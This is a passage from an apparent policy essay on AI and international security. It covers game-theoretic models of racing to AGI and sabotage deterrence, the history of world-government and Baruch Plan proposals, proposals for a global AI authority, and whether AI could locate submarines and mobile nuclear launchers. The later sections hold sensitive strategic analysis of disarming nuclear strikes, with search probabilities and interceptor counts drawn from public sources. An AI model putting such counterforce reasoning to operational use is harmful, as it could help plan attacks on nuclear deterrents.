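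Neither state in the model can sabotage the other. If the rival were certain to deploy unless stopped, then on the same numbers a state would do better to attempt sabotage than to deploy its own unsafe AGI, as long as sabotage had more than an 8 percent chance of success. Even if the attempt carried a 4 percent risk of a war counted as a loss of 1,000, the required chance would rise only to 16 percent. This is an argument for MAIM, although leaders who thought the risk of war was much higher would reach a different conclusion.

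Better information would not always help. Tan expects inspections to calm the early stages of a race, when they show that a rival is still far from AGI. Near the end, the trailing state might learn from them that it was about to lose and rush out an unsafe system. Under MAIM, it could also use the inspections to decide when to attack.

### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing is in a state's own interest, leaving aside what would be good for the world. They score the outcomes for one state, first as supporters of a race would, and then adjust the scores in two steps.

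| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | Adding the risks of a race | Also doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On the original scores, a state should race whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a two-sided race because such a race would make several disasters more likely, including an AI takeover, a preventive war and nuclear escalation. If racing doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaced it. Legislation and treaties cannot speed up to match. Tests for dangerous abilities would also be much less useful, since a state that stopped when a model failed one would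 risk falling behind.

They lower the score for racing alone for three reasons. The winner might not achieve dominance, as they argue when discussing the size of a lead. A rival could sabotage the project, and the winner could lose control of its own AI.

Even the final scores do not make restraint the better choice by themselves, because racing scores as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore rely on a further claim, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race against a state that races, restraint scores better only if it lowers the chance of the rival racing to below two thirds. They warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but their argument still requires restraint to have some influence on the rival.

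They thought in July 2025 that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. A government that treated a race as inevitable might therefore start one. Ferguson, writing in 2026, believed the United States and China were already racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider MAIM one way to discourage a rival from racing, but they expect it to work only for a time. Better algorithms, and methods of training a model across many sites, would eventually make the largest datacentres unnecessary and leave a saboteur without obvious targets. MAIM also depends on leaders on both sides already believing in it, because a government that did not expect an attack could provoke one without meaning to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say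 whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They prefer international agreements backed by verification and penalties, though they admit there are few concrete proposals for penalties likely to influence a major power.

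## The case that dangerous weapons lead states to a world authority

In 1946 the United States proposed that the United Nations put atomic energy under an international authority and punish any state that defied it, including major powers, which could not have vetoed the punishment. Many scientists and philosophers had decided within weeks of Hiroshima that rival governments could not safely own atomic weapons and would have to accept a common authority. People who want a global authority over AI now make much the same argument.

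### Einstein, Russell and the one-world movement

In *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), the philosopher Bertrand Russell concluded that either war or civilisation had to end. He began the article three days after the bombing of Hiroshima and heard about Nagasaki while writing it. He argued that ending war would require an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and armed forces to protect both. He thought no state could resist such an authority.

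He also feared that the idea was Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of destroying the other. He saw a less appealing alternative, in which the United States would use its temporary lead to make every country either disarm or join a close military alliance with it, even if this took one or two short wars. Failing that, he hoped that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to dominate the rest peacefully.

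Albert Einstein wanted the great powers to form a world government by agreement. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* reports that in October 1945 he joined a senator, a Supreme Court justice and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World". A month later he proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes him as saying that this government, not the United Nations, should receive the secret of the bomb. By 1947 he thought a world government was certain to come and that the only question was how much harm it would involve. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he accepted that forbidding members to leave might lead to civil war.

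In a lecture reported by The Spectator (1947), Russell argued that a ban on the bomb, a much smaller step than world government, would fail. He thought inspectors might stop states from making bombs in peacetime, but not once a war had begun. The war itself therefore had to be prevented, and he believed that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent it.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted from the start that the atomic bomb would lead states to a world government. In *The Atomic Issue*, which Providence magazine reprinted in 2020, he observed that two or three great powers ran the world and that the new United Nations had not increased the trust between them. The bomb made a world government more desirable without creating the trust needed to form one.

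### What the Baruch Plan would have created

In early 1946 a group led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, recommended that an international agency own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. They did not believe inspectors could reliably tell a country's peaceful atomic work from the early stages of a bomb. If the agency alone could lawfully mine or enrich uranium, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions, because any national mine or enrichment plant would be a violation. The agency would also spread its plants among several countries, so a government that seized the plants on its soil would not gain a decisive lead.

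J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, did much to shape this plan. That June he explained it to the public in an article, quoted in Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government*, and agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). According to Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Baruch had changed the plan so that the United States would hand over nothing until a thorough inspection system was complete. His version also let the Security Council act at once against any state with its own atomic project, and no member could veto the punishment.

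The Soviet Union already had an atomic bomb project, and Stalin knew that the Americans knew. If he had accepted the Baruch Plan, he would have invited punishment he could not block. Soviet diplomats wanted atomic weapons banned before inspections began, not after. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote in late 1946, and the talks dragged on until the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

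American leaders also had doubts. Craig writes that President Truman and his advisers had already shelved the original version after discovering Soviet atomic espionage, because they feared that the United States would give up the bomb and then learn that the Soviet Union had secretly built one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough. On a simple average, an agreement with a 1 percent chance of failure is still worth signing unless being cheated is more than 99 times as bad as an honest agreement is good. The Chiefs presumably thought it was, since a disarmed country facing a secret arsenal might lose its independence. But an arms race could also end in catastrophe, and a government that feared this enough would have accepted a 99 percent guarantee.

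The Soviet refusal divided Einstein and Russell. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, reconstructs their quarrel from marks that Einstein made on one of Russell's articles in 1947. Einstein thought the plan was sensible but lopsided, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory immediately while the United States chose when to give up its bombs. He also thought Soviet leaders feared that large numbers of Western inspectors would threaten their hold on the country. Russell replied that frightening Russia was the only hope for peace. He wanted to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control, a policy that Perkins (1994) distinguishes from calling for war outright. The American government never made that threat, even while it alone had the bomb.

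Historians still disagree about whether a fairer plan could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, and they attribute its loss to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Craig thinks the obstacle was more basic, because neither state would disarm for anything weaker than a true world government. His evidence shows that both rejected a weak authority, but not that they would have accepted a strong one. Stalin also worried about who would run the agency, and he would have had more reason to worry if it had been more powerful.

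### Wendt's five stages

Einstein thought a world government was certain to come. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) tries to explain why, and guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years. His world state would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their armies, as long as they no longer decided alone whether to use them.

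Wendt believes that two pressures push states toward a world authority. First, states that distrust each other compete for better weapons, so war between equals becomes increasingly destructive. Second, people struggle for recognition, an idea he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. They want others to accept them as persons with rights, both as individuals and as members of a nation, and some will die for it. In 1945 most people lived in empires that denied them this recognition, and they fought for states of their own. Wendt adds that even the powerful gain little from forced recognition, because a master can win respect worth having only by treating the slave as an equal.

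Each of Wendt's stages solves a problem left by the one before, though the world may skip a stage or slip back.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since all are enemies | States conquer each other or wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, but not an end to limited wars | Wars cost more, and citizens do not want to die in them |
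| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any member can leave, rearm or change its mind |
| World state | A common authority over the use of force | Wendt expects it to last |

Wendt does not think that dangerous weapons would be enough to create a world authority. Nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. They also face a problem that Hobbes never solved, which is that nobody can safely disarm first until an authority exists to protect those who obey it. Wendt thinks states will take that step only when people's sense of "we" has grown to include foreigners. A frightening new form of AI could arrive within a few years, but a shared identity among Americans, Russians and Chinese would presumably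 take generations to develop.

The great powers have the least to gain from joining a world authority. Wendt expects smaller states and armed groups to acquire more destructive weapons, and some smaller states to unite into new great powers, until it becomes too dangerous for the United States to stay outside. This could happen if AI spread widely, but if AI instead concentrated power in one or two countries, they would be under less pressure to join.

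*Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015) cites as evidence an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, compared with fewer than 200 states today. Wendt also points to the growth of the European Union and the habit of seeking United Nations approval for wars. Since then, Britain left the European Union in 2020 and Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both against the trend he describes. The theory allows for such setbacks, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

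Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable, and that people's choices affect only how it forms and how long that takes. Shannon (2005) rejects this in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objecting that very little except death is beyond human free will. Inevitability is a very strong claim to base on a historical tendency, even a long one.

### Deudney's alternative to a world state

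Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy unsafe, but he does not want a world state. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he explains that large states usually formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when several groups united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons block the first route because they make it harder for states to conquer each other, even though they make it easier for states to destroy each other. The second route is unavailable because the world as a whole has no outside enemy.

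Deudney proposes that states bind one another through increasingly authoritative arms control while reducing their nuclear forces and making them slower to use. A global agency might, for example, hold part of the launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. No president could then order a sudden strike alone. But each country would depend on the agency for its second strike, so an aggressor would have a reason to disable the agency first.

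Craig doubts that illiberal nuclear powers would accept such an order, because he thinks it would amount to American rule. He wants a world state that takes possession of every nuclear weapon, since a weaker authority could not force a nuclear power to obey. But he also says states will refuse a world government dominated by one of them, and he does not explain how to create one that no state dominates.

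Deudney did not expect any state on Earth to regain the overwhelming advantage that conquest requires. Some people think AI could give a state that advantage through nuclear primacy. If they are right, a world state could come about by conquest after all.

### Waltz's case for many armed states

Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, thought the world was safer without a common authority. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he argued that states tend to balance against the strongest power, by arming themselves or forming alliances, because it is most able to threaten their independence. If one state tried to rule the world, the others would therefore unite against it. He thought even a world government created by agreement would be dangerous, since states would prepare for a civil war over who controlled it.

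Two years later Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might do more good than harm. In Craig's summary, nuclear deterrence is close to a perfect defence, and a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war. On this view, a terrible weapon makes world government unnecessary because everyone can see how much harm it would do.

Craig replies that anarchy and nuclear arsenals together will eventually produce a nuclear war. The disagreement depends heavily on how likely such a war is in a given year. If the annual chance were 1 percent, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test without one, so its survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is lower than that. The chance of a war over the next 200 years, the longer of Wendt's two estimates, would be 87 percent. If the annual chance were 0.1 percent, the chance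 over 200 years would be 18 percent, which some people might accept to avoid the dangers of a world state. Nobody knows the true rate, and AI could change it.

Wendt asks why the long decline in the number of states should stop before only one is left. Waltz's account of nuclear weapons suggests that it could stop because weak states can now deter conquest. But states need time to balance against a rival, so a sudden jump in one state's AI could undermine this answer as much as it could undermine Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case.

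### Tyranny without a refuge

Einstein found refuge from Hitler in the United States in 1933, as the introduction to his *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) recalls. Under a tyrannical world government, he would have had nowhere to go, and no foreign army could have defeated the regime.

Deudney objects that a world state could kill many of its own people, as other governments have, with nobody left to stop it. He thinks that because it would have no foreign enemies, its founders could deny it the armed power that ordinary states need. But Craig is right that an authority without such power could not disarm a nuclear state, and one that could disarm Russia could also oppress anyone else.

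Wendt answers that no state could conquer the world, so a world state would have to grow by consent, and its members would insist on checks and balances. He points out that India is a democracy with more than a billion people and hundreds of languages. He thinks a world empire that denied its subjects equal standing would not last, because they would keep fighting to get it. He also argues that anarchy is itself a kind of despotism, citing the thousands of Iraqis who died after the American invasion of 2003 with no say in the decision and no means of redress.

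The last of these is his best argument, because defenders of the present system often ignore the foreigners whom powerful states kill. AI could overturn the assumptions behind the others. If a lead in AI made conquest possible, a world state would not need consent. Even if an empire had to fall eventually, it could last for generations. Tyrants have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, so an empire with automated police and armies might stay in power longer.

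### Proposals for a global AI authority

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. They admit that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that there is no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may require something on that scale. Guerreschi also draws the nuclear comparison, in the title of *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a Baruch Plan*.

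The most far-reaching proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid anyone else to do so and would share the benefits, but companies could still build AI for narrow tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

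Others would start with a ban. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for prohibiting superintelligence for about 20 years while states build a lasting system of international oversight. *Cold War to Code War*, also from ControlAI, concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. The group wants AI agreements to make giving it up politically easier.

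Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes a plan that would require less of governments. Members of a club of states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. The plan would leave power with the states that already lead, as many countries complain the nuclear order does.

A single project would raise the problem of tyranny again, because whoever controlled it might have the only superintelligence in the world. Member states could reduce this danger if each were able to shut the project down, much as Deudney proposes that states restrain one another. But any one of them could then halt the work for selfish reasons.

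Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws the more modest lesson from 1946 that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. In 1957, after the Baruch Plan had failed, states created a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What AI shares with the bomb

Fear of a rival's monopoly has returned with AI. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would look just as unfair to its rivals. The order of concessions would matter again. If China had to admit inspectors before the United States gave up control of its best models, Chinese leaders could make the same complaint Einstein made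 on the Soviet Union's behalf.

AI would probably be harder to inspect than atomic energy would have been in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report could single out uranium mines and enrichment plants because few other activities resembled them. AI chips are harder to single out because ordinary businesses use the same ones, and better algorithms keep reducing the number that a project needs. If that number fell by two thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. Unlike a bomb, a finished model could also be copied by a thief.

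Private ownership is a larger break with the past. In 1946 the American government owned both the bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer them to an international agency. Today companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them for ordinary civilian work. A government that joined a global project would have to take over or restrict some of its most valuable businesses, and those businesses would resist. But governments are used to regulating companies and may find that easier than giving up their own weapons.

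People also disagree about the danger. After Hiroshima nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do to a city, but many governments do not believe that superintelligence is near or that its makers might lose control of it. If they came to believe this, even the leading state would have a reason to accept outside control, because its own AI could threaten it. The United States did not have this reason in 1946.

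The hardest difference to overcome is that Baruch's penalties would have fallen on a Soviet Union with no atomic bomb, whereas an AI authority would have to punish nuclear powers. The licensing body proposed in *Genesis* faces the same difficulty. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that mutual vulnerability made the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons possible, and it may also help the United States and China agree. But the authority could not force either country to stay in without controlling that country's nuclear weapons as well as its AI.

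## Whether AI can find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces

To disarm a nuclear power by force, a rival state or a world authority would have to find nearly all of its weapons and destroy them before their crews fire. Analysts were debating whether this was becoming possible well before recent advances in AI. Lieber and Press (2017) started the current round of that debate in *The New Era of Counterforce*, arguing that accurate missiles and better sensors were eroding states' ability to protect and hide their arsenals.

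Their clearest evidence concerns silos. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their own Belfer Center summary, reports that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017 better navigation and guidance had raised this to about 90 percent. Ludvik (2017), reviewing their work in *Article Review 88*, adds that a Cold War attacker could not simply send more warheads to the same silo, because one that missed might destroy the next as it arrived. Modern warheads may fail in flight, but they rarely miss, so an attacker can send several.

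Suppose an attacker fires at 200 silos, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. Two warheads per silo would leave an average of two silos standing, and would destroy all 200 only 13 percent of the time. Three per silo, or 600 warheads, would raise that to 82 percent. The owner might also launch on warning, emptying the silos before the warheads arrived. Pimpale points out that submarine missiles on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which would leave little time for that decision.

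Rivals already know where each other's silos are, so AI could make more difference to the parts of a disarming strike where the attacker lacks information.

### Listening for submarines

Radar and light don't travel far in seawater, so navies find submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar picks up a submarine's own noise without revealing the listener. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the best case for AI is that software could filter noise out of data from thousands of sensors and combine traces too faint for human operators to notice, such as sounds, magnetic disturbances, surface wakes and intercepted signals.

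Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects AI to help less in finding submarines than it might seem. Submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Shipping has also made parts of the sea louder. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in power. If sound spread evenly in all directions, each decade's increase would cut the distance at which a given sonar could hear a submarine by about two thirds. Software would have to become ten times better at picking out weak signals to make up for the added noise.

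Better algorithms cannot recover information that the sensors never collected, and making a program more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal comes from a submarine. A program that made a million such decisions an hour and raised a false alarm once in every 100,000 would report ten nonexistent submarines an hour. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become dense enough, tracking programs can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power.

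*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that, of the technologies that feature most in this debate, only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He judged the AI from unclassified demonstrations, according to the abstract of his talk *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, so a navy with a secret method might do better. Other experts are much more worried. The ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warns in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable".

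Stefanick gives an example that shows the scale of the search. Ten American attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each hunter travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres. The Americans know which fifth of the area each target is in, nobody interferes with them, and there are no false alarms. If the targets stayed still, two hunters could sweep each zone in about 63 days. But a moving target can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The standard formula for a random search puts the chance of finding a given target within t days at

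1 − e^(−t/63)

The search takes about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding any one target. The chance of finding all five is only about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180. American missile submarines patrol an area roughly ten times larger, so searching for them would take about ten times as long.

By the same formula, if AI doubled the detection range, the chance of finding all five targets within 60 days would rise from about 10 percent to 45 percent. A fivefold increase in range would raise it to 96 percent. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the range requires detecting signals 4 times weaker, and increasing it fivefold requires detecting signals 25 times weaker. Gradual progress might achieve the first but probably not the second. The hunters would also have to track each submarine they found until they had found the rest.

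### Following submarines from port

A navy can avoid having to search for a submarine by following it from the moment it leaves port, as the United States did in the Cold War. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." Lieber and Press write that during some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

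Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied this episode, and Winter-Levy summarises their work in the 80,000 Hours interview. They argue that the American advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s was larger than people commonly acknowledge, because the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them.

This history is weaker evidence about submarines today. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness it had over the Soviet navy. The United States also has fewer submarines to trail others, with 50 attack submarines in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would want many of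 those 50 to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can defend them with aircraft, mines and sensors on the seabed. A missile submarine that suspects an American submarine is following it can lead its pursuer past one of those sensors. Russia is also developing the Surrogat, an underwater drone designed to imitate a submarine, with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. A simpler decoy could play a recording of a submarine.

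Better sensing may protect missile submarines more than it endangers them. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese sensor network with five layers, from the seabed to space, which they see as a threat to American and allied submarines in the western Pacific. If the network works, it would also make it harder for American submarines to hunt China's missile submarines. In *China’s Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) calls China's wider naval build-up arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War.

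Stefanick's confidence depends on both sides improving their sensors at about the same pace. In that case the defender benefits more, because sensors are easier to run near home than across an ocean. A state with a large lead in AI might overcome that advantage. The US government cleared his paper for release in February 2024, so its account of what AI can do with sonar data is nearly three years old, but the limits set by noise and distance have not changed.

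### Radar, lasers and underwater drones

Pimpale thinks large numbers of satellites could find submarines by radar. A moving submarine disturbs the water, and the disturbance can reach the surface, where radar may detect it through cloud and at night. Stefanick accepts that this works under the right conditions. But the disturbance is strongest when a submarine moves fast and near the surface, and missile submarines on patrol move slowly and stay deep. In a Chinese simulation he quotes, the chance of detection falls dramatically at low speed, at greater depth or in high wind. He knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably find deep, slow submarines in the open ocean without many false alarms.

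Lasers could, in principle, find a stationary submarine. Pimpale says that lasers at certain frequencies can detect one within 200 metres of the surface, which covers typical operating depths, but only in clear weather. Stefanick calculates that a satellite passing over at 7 kilometres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times. This would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts. If its beam covered a strip 10 metres wide, one satellite would need about four and a half years to scan 10 million square kilometres once. Scanning that area daily would take about 1,650 such beams, even if they never passed over land.

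Cheap satellites might let a country launch enough of them to track submarines, but clouds would still block their view. Clouds cover between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait, for example, and a few hours of cloud could be enough to lose track of a submarine. Other objects about 10 metres across would also look like targets, so the defender could scatter decoys.

Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull only within about a kilometre. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Some developers claim that new quantum sensors could detect a submarine at 6 kilometres. That range would help an aircraft confirm a contact but would not help much in searching an ocean. Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors do not address the limits that matter.

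Underwater drones would have to follow a submarine after something else had found it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes a hypothetical fleet of thousands of AI-guided vessels doing this. The drones' endurance is still a problem. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study of a large drone with an improved power source. The drone could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, so it would run out of energy after about 12 days, whereas a missile submarine can stay submerged for months.

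The drones would therefore have to work in relays, each calling another to take over. Stefanick assumes they could signal over 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. If the signals carried only 5 kilometres, it would take 400,000. He calls this impractical, but that judgment depends partly on price. If AI cut the cost of a drone to $1 million, 100,000 of them would cost $100 billion, which a great power could afford. The harder problem is that the submarine could hear the drones' signals.

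As of late 2026, no navy has publicly shown that it can track missile submarines across an ocean from space or with drones. Pimpale expects the United States to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

### The chance of finding every submarine

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to find all of its rival's submarines at the same time. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 percent, the chance of finding all ten rises to about 90 percent. That still leaves a 10 percent chance of missing at least one, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, which could destroy most of the attacker's large cities.

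| Submarines at sea | Chance of finding all, at 95% each | Chance of finding all, at 99% each | Chance needed for each to find all 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.9% |

Assuming that each submarine is found or missed independently of the others may make the attacker's task look harder than it is. If all ten submarines share a design, patrol the same waters or use the same radio procedures, a method that finds one may find them all. In the extreme case, a method with a 95 percent chance of working finds either every submarine or none. On average half a submarine still escapes, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 60 to 95 percent.

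But when such a method fails, all ten submarines survive. The attacker might not know beforehand whether the method had found the submarines or only decoys. A defender that uses submarines of different designs in different oceans is less likely to lose them all to one method. Russia already divides its fleet between the Arctic and the Pacific, but Britain has fewer options with only four submarines, all of the same design.

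### Mobile launchers

AI is probably better suited to finding mobile launchers than submarines, because an image of a truck contains much more information than a faint sound. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can photograph them and use the pictures to train a program. In most public models, the attacker then bombards the area around each launcher with nuclear warheads. Winter-Levy says AI might shrink both the area to search and the area to bombard by orders of magnitude.

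In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press contrast this with the radar satellites, drones and ground sensors available by 2017, and use North Korea's roads to show how much those sensors could cover. Ludvik points out that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China.

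More frequent images would help an attacker only up to a point. In the earlier example, a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes half an hour to arrive. If satellites pass over every two hours, the launcher may have two and a half hours to move between the last image and the warhead's arrival, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 17,700 square kilometres. Passes every five minutes would reduce that area to about 960 square kilometres, and even continuous coverage would reduce it only to the earlier figure of about 700. With continuous coverage, a missile that arrived in 10 minutes would cut the area to about 80 square kilometres, but only for launchers within its range. An attacker that could redirect warheads in flight would need to cover much less ground.

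Continuous radar coverage would take at least 50 satellites and probably cost a few hundred billion dollars, unless AI made satellites much cheaper. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) explains that one radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view, and that analysts who ignore these limits have overestimated what the radar can do. The first mode loses a crew that stops under a bridge, and an operator using the second has to know roughly where to look.

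In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald models how an attacker might combine radar with other sensors. He concludes that simple changes in how crews operate can easily protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them in the near future. Lalwani says hiders can use nets and decoys, and can also move in short bursts at moments that suit them. In a crisis they could also attack the satellites, though this might look like the start of a war.

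Decoys and ordinary trucks make mobile launchers hard to identify by pattern recognition. Suppose China's 132 long-range launchers are on roads with 100,000 other heavy trucks, and a program classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly. It would flag about 131 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks. *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* (Payne and Schneider, 2025) puts America's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,660. Sending just one warhead to each flagged vehicle would use more than two thirds of them, and the strike would probably still miss a launcher.

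An attacker could improve on this by watching each garrison and following every vehicle that left, much as the US Navy once followed submarines from port. This would exclude most ordinary trucks, since few start their journeys at a missile base. But the defender could send several identical vehicles into a tunnel and bring them out by different exits, so that the attacker would have to follow all of them.

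The best recent evidence in the attacker's favour comes from Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the next ones, as Israel destroyed mobile launchers and storage sites. CSIS thinks China's planners should worry. The campaign shows that an attacker can find and destroy mobile launchers with conventional weapons. But Israel did this over days, after largely overcoming Iran's air defences, and Iran kept firing. If those later missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the campaign would have been a catastrophe for Israel.

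### Missile defence and Golden Dome

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every weapon, because it could intercept the few that were launched in response. The current American system can do little of this. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes it as a modest defence designed only for limited attacks from countries like North Korea.

President Donald Trump wants a much larger missile defense system. In *Reinforce the Gates*, Spadiliero (2026) dates the project to an order of 27 January 2025, which called for a shield against any foreign aerial attack. The project, now called Golden Dome, is part of the 2026 National Defense Strategy, according to Air University's *Strategic Realignment and Evolving Integrated Air and Ballistic Missile Defense*. Another Air University paper says President Reagan's version failed partly because of its cost and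 partly because interceptors in space were still decades from being ready.

Estimates of the cost of a missile shield differ widely because they describe different systems. In May 2025 Trump put it at about $175 billion. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Much of the expense comes from putting interceptors in orbit, where most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If 2 percent were within reach of a launch, only about 200 of 10,000 interceptors could be used, and a retaliating state could fire all its surviving missiles at once.

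The hardest job for AI would be telling warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon can travel alongside a heavy warhead for most of the flight. Designers also make decoys look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. AI could compare data from many sensors and look for small differences in how the objects move or cool, within the half hour a missile takes to arrive.

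AI can ease the trade-off a missile defence faces between saving interceptors and stopping every warhead, but it doesn't remove it. Suppose ten missiles survive a first strike, and each releases one warhead and nine decoys. With interceptors as accurate as today's, stopping one object with 99 percent confidence takes six shots. A defence that could not tell warheads from decoys would need 600 interceptors, and there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one warhead got through. If AI recognises 95 percent of the warheads and mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for warheads, the defence needs only about 110 interceptors, but the chance that at least one warhead gets through rises to 46 percent. Operators could reduce that chance by having the program shoot at more of the objects it is unsure about, but this would use more interceptors.

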